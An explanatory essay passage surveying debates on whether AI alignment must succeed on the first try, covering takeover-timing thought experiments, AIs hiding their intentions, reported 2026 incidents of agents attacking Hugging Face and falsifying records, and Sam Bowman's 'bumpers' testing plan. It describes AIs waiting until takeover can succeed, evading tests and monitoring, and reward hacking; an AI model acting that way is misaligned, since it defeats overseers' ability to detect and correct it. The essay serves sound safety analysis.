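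The main reason to think the first powerful systems must work without a failed trial is that an AI with bad aims has a motive to behave well until it can win. A commenter on Barak's post gives an example. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will attack once it believes the chance is 23 per cent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and attacks on day 23. A careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then attack on day 18, with an 18 per cent chance of success, and the company could learn from the attempt if it failed. But if the AI waits until it is 99 per cent sure of winning, the same trick provokes an attack with a 94 per cent chance of success. The company wouldn't know in advance how sure its AI needed to be before attacking.

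Barak answers that many copies of many models will be running, and that even if all of them calculate correctly, some of those that try to escape will get caught. If each of 1,000 AIs independently has a 1 per cent chance of acting too soon, at least one almost certainly will. But if the AIs are copies that reason alike, they may all wait.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, describes a harder case in the same discussion. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, and AIs can take over together at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs they catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Just below X, researchers couldn't easily tell whether a new method had made an AI honest or better at hiding its intentions. Greenblatt calls this example relatively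 pessimistic. He agrees with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study in advance AIs that hide their intentions, but he worries that they won't have enough time or enough different AIs to study.

The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's expectations fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't wait for a better moment, and the harm was visible and limited. They also tried to falsify records, so hidden behaviour appeared in a weak form while people could still study it. But clumsy misbehaviour by today's AIs doesn't show that more capable ones will be clumsy too. If incidents become rarer in a few years, AIs may have become either safer or better at not getting caught.

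This ambiguity underlies a common complaint about the book. A LessWrong discussion, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, quotes critics from the AI company Mechanize, who say that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a theory that data could prove false. One reply in the discussion is that AIs that know they can't take over may not try. If so, both sides would predict good behaviour from today's AIs, so observing it can't do much to settle the argument.

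Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' minds. One reader said that either of two results would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was for models to almost never fail at tasks they can already do, with no lying in their reasoning and no deleted codebases. The second was for researchers to completely understand GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Both suggestions are useful because people could check them now, without waiting for a dangerous AI.

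### The dispute in 2026

Some specialists have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, reports that fewer researchers now think they must get alignment right the first time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his AI safety job in December, thinks developers can fail many times and still recover. He doesn't expect a new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage suddenly, because new models are so expensive and improve so slowly during training. David Dalrymple, the first author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The lower estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress.

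The same article shows how much this optimism depends on AIs staying near human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working when they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely as AIs become more powerful than people, because many more actions then become possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the line between before and after, although Amodei is much less sure of disaster.

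*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post revisiting Yudkowsky's list after four years, argues that developers only had to cope with one change in models at a time, such as from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so their alignment methods for GPT-3 did not need to work on GPT-5.4. A critic replied that this works for current models but becomes dangerous with an AI that is working against its developers, who would be relying on it not to do anything drastic before they had updated their defences. The author had already conceded that a sharp jump in ability would matter a great deal, and said the main disagreement is over when it will come and how much useful work AIs will do before then.

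Another 2026 essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, uses the same list to measure progress. It describes a lot of progress, much of it in the last few years, but concludes that the work will "very likely not" be finished in time.

### Catching misalignment in time

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed a plan for developers who don't expect to understand alignment in time. He compares it to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The first throw doesn't need to be accurate if the barriers reliably knock the ball back on course. The plan is for early AGI, by which Bowman means AIs about as good as human experts in at least some important fields.

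1. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text.
2. They train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, using current methods.
3. During this training, they test it for misalignment in many different ways, including by examining its internal activity.
4. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause.
5. They return to an earlier version of the model and train it again, with a change that addresses the cause.
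6. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the same problems keep coming back, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems so hard.
7. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, and go back to step 4 if necessary.

Bowman hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through it is very likely to be aligned, though he isn't certain of either. The plan assumes that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do irreversible harm, some known method can reveal the misalignment before the harm occurs. He expects about half a dozen well-made methods to be enough, but doesn't think any one would be on its own. To evade them all, a model would have to tell real opportunities to do harm from fake ones, and keep every sign of its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal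 activity.

He also recommends that a team with full knowledge of the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. If the team succeeds, the tests need work. Failure is only indirect evidence that the tests are good enough, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

Repeating the process creates a problem, because the model that finally passes may be a bad one that is able to pass anyway. Suppose each training attempt has a fixed chance of producing a bad model, good models always pass, and developers keep trying until a model passes.

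| Chance that an attempt produces a bad model | Share of bad models that the tests miss | Average number of attempts | Chance that the model that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 5% | 17 | 83% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91 | 9% |

The same tests that work well when alignment is fairly easy can be nearly useless when it is hard. A long series of failed attempts is therefore a warning, unless developers have good reason to think they have fixed the cause. Retraining may also teach models to avoid the tests, a danger the example leaves out. Bowman thinks developers with a full set of excellent tests might safely go through thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

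When Bowman wrote, he knew of essentially no naturally arising misaligned model that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. For example, Anthropic had found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and had partly corrected it. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence. By OpenAI's account, its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time, but that monitoring wasn't running during the attack, and the victim noticed first.

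Misalignment may also become harder to detect. A critic in the 2026 LessWrong discussion says that Anthropic's own reports give less assurance about its newer models than about earlier ones. Some of Anthropic's evidence that the newer models aren't misaligned depends on their lacking the ability to hide misalignment, and the critic thinks they are starting to acquire that ability.

Bowman expects the plan to start failing when AIs become much better than people at reasoning, particularly about safety, because they may get around the tests in ways no human team would have thought of. He hopes that by then human-level AIs will be doing much of the safety research. If one of those AIs had passed the tests without being aligned, it could help design the tests for its successors.
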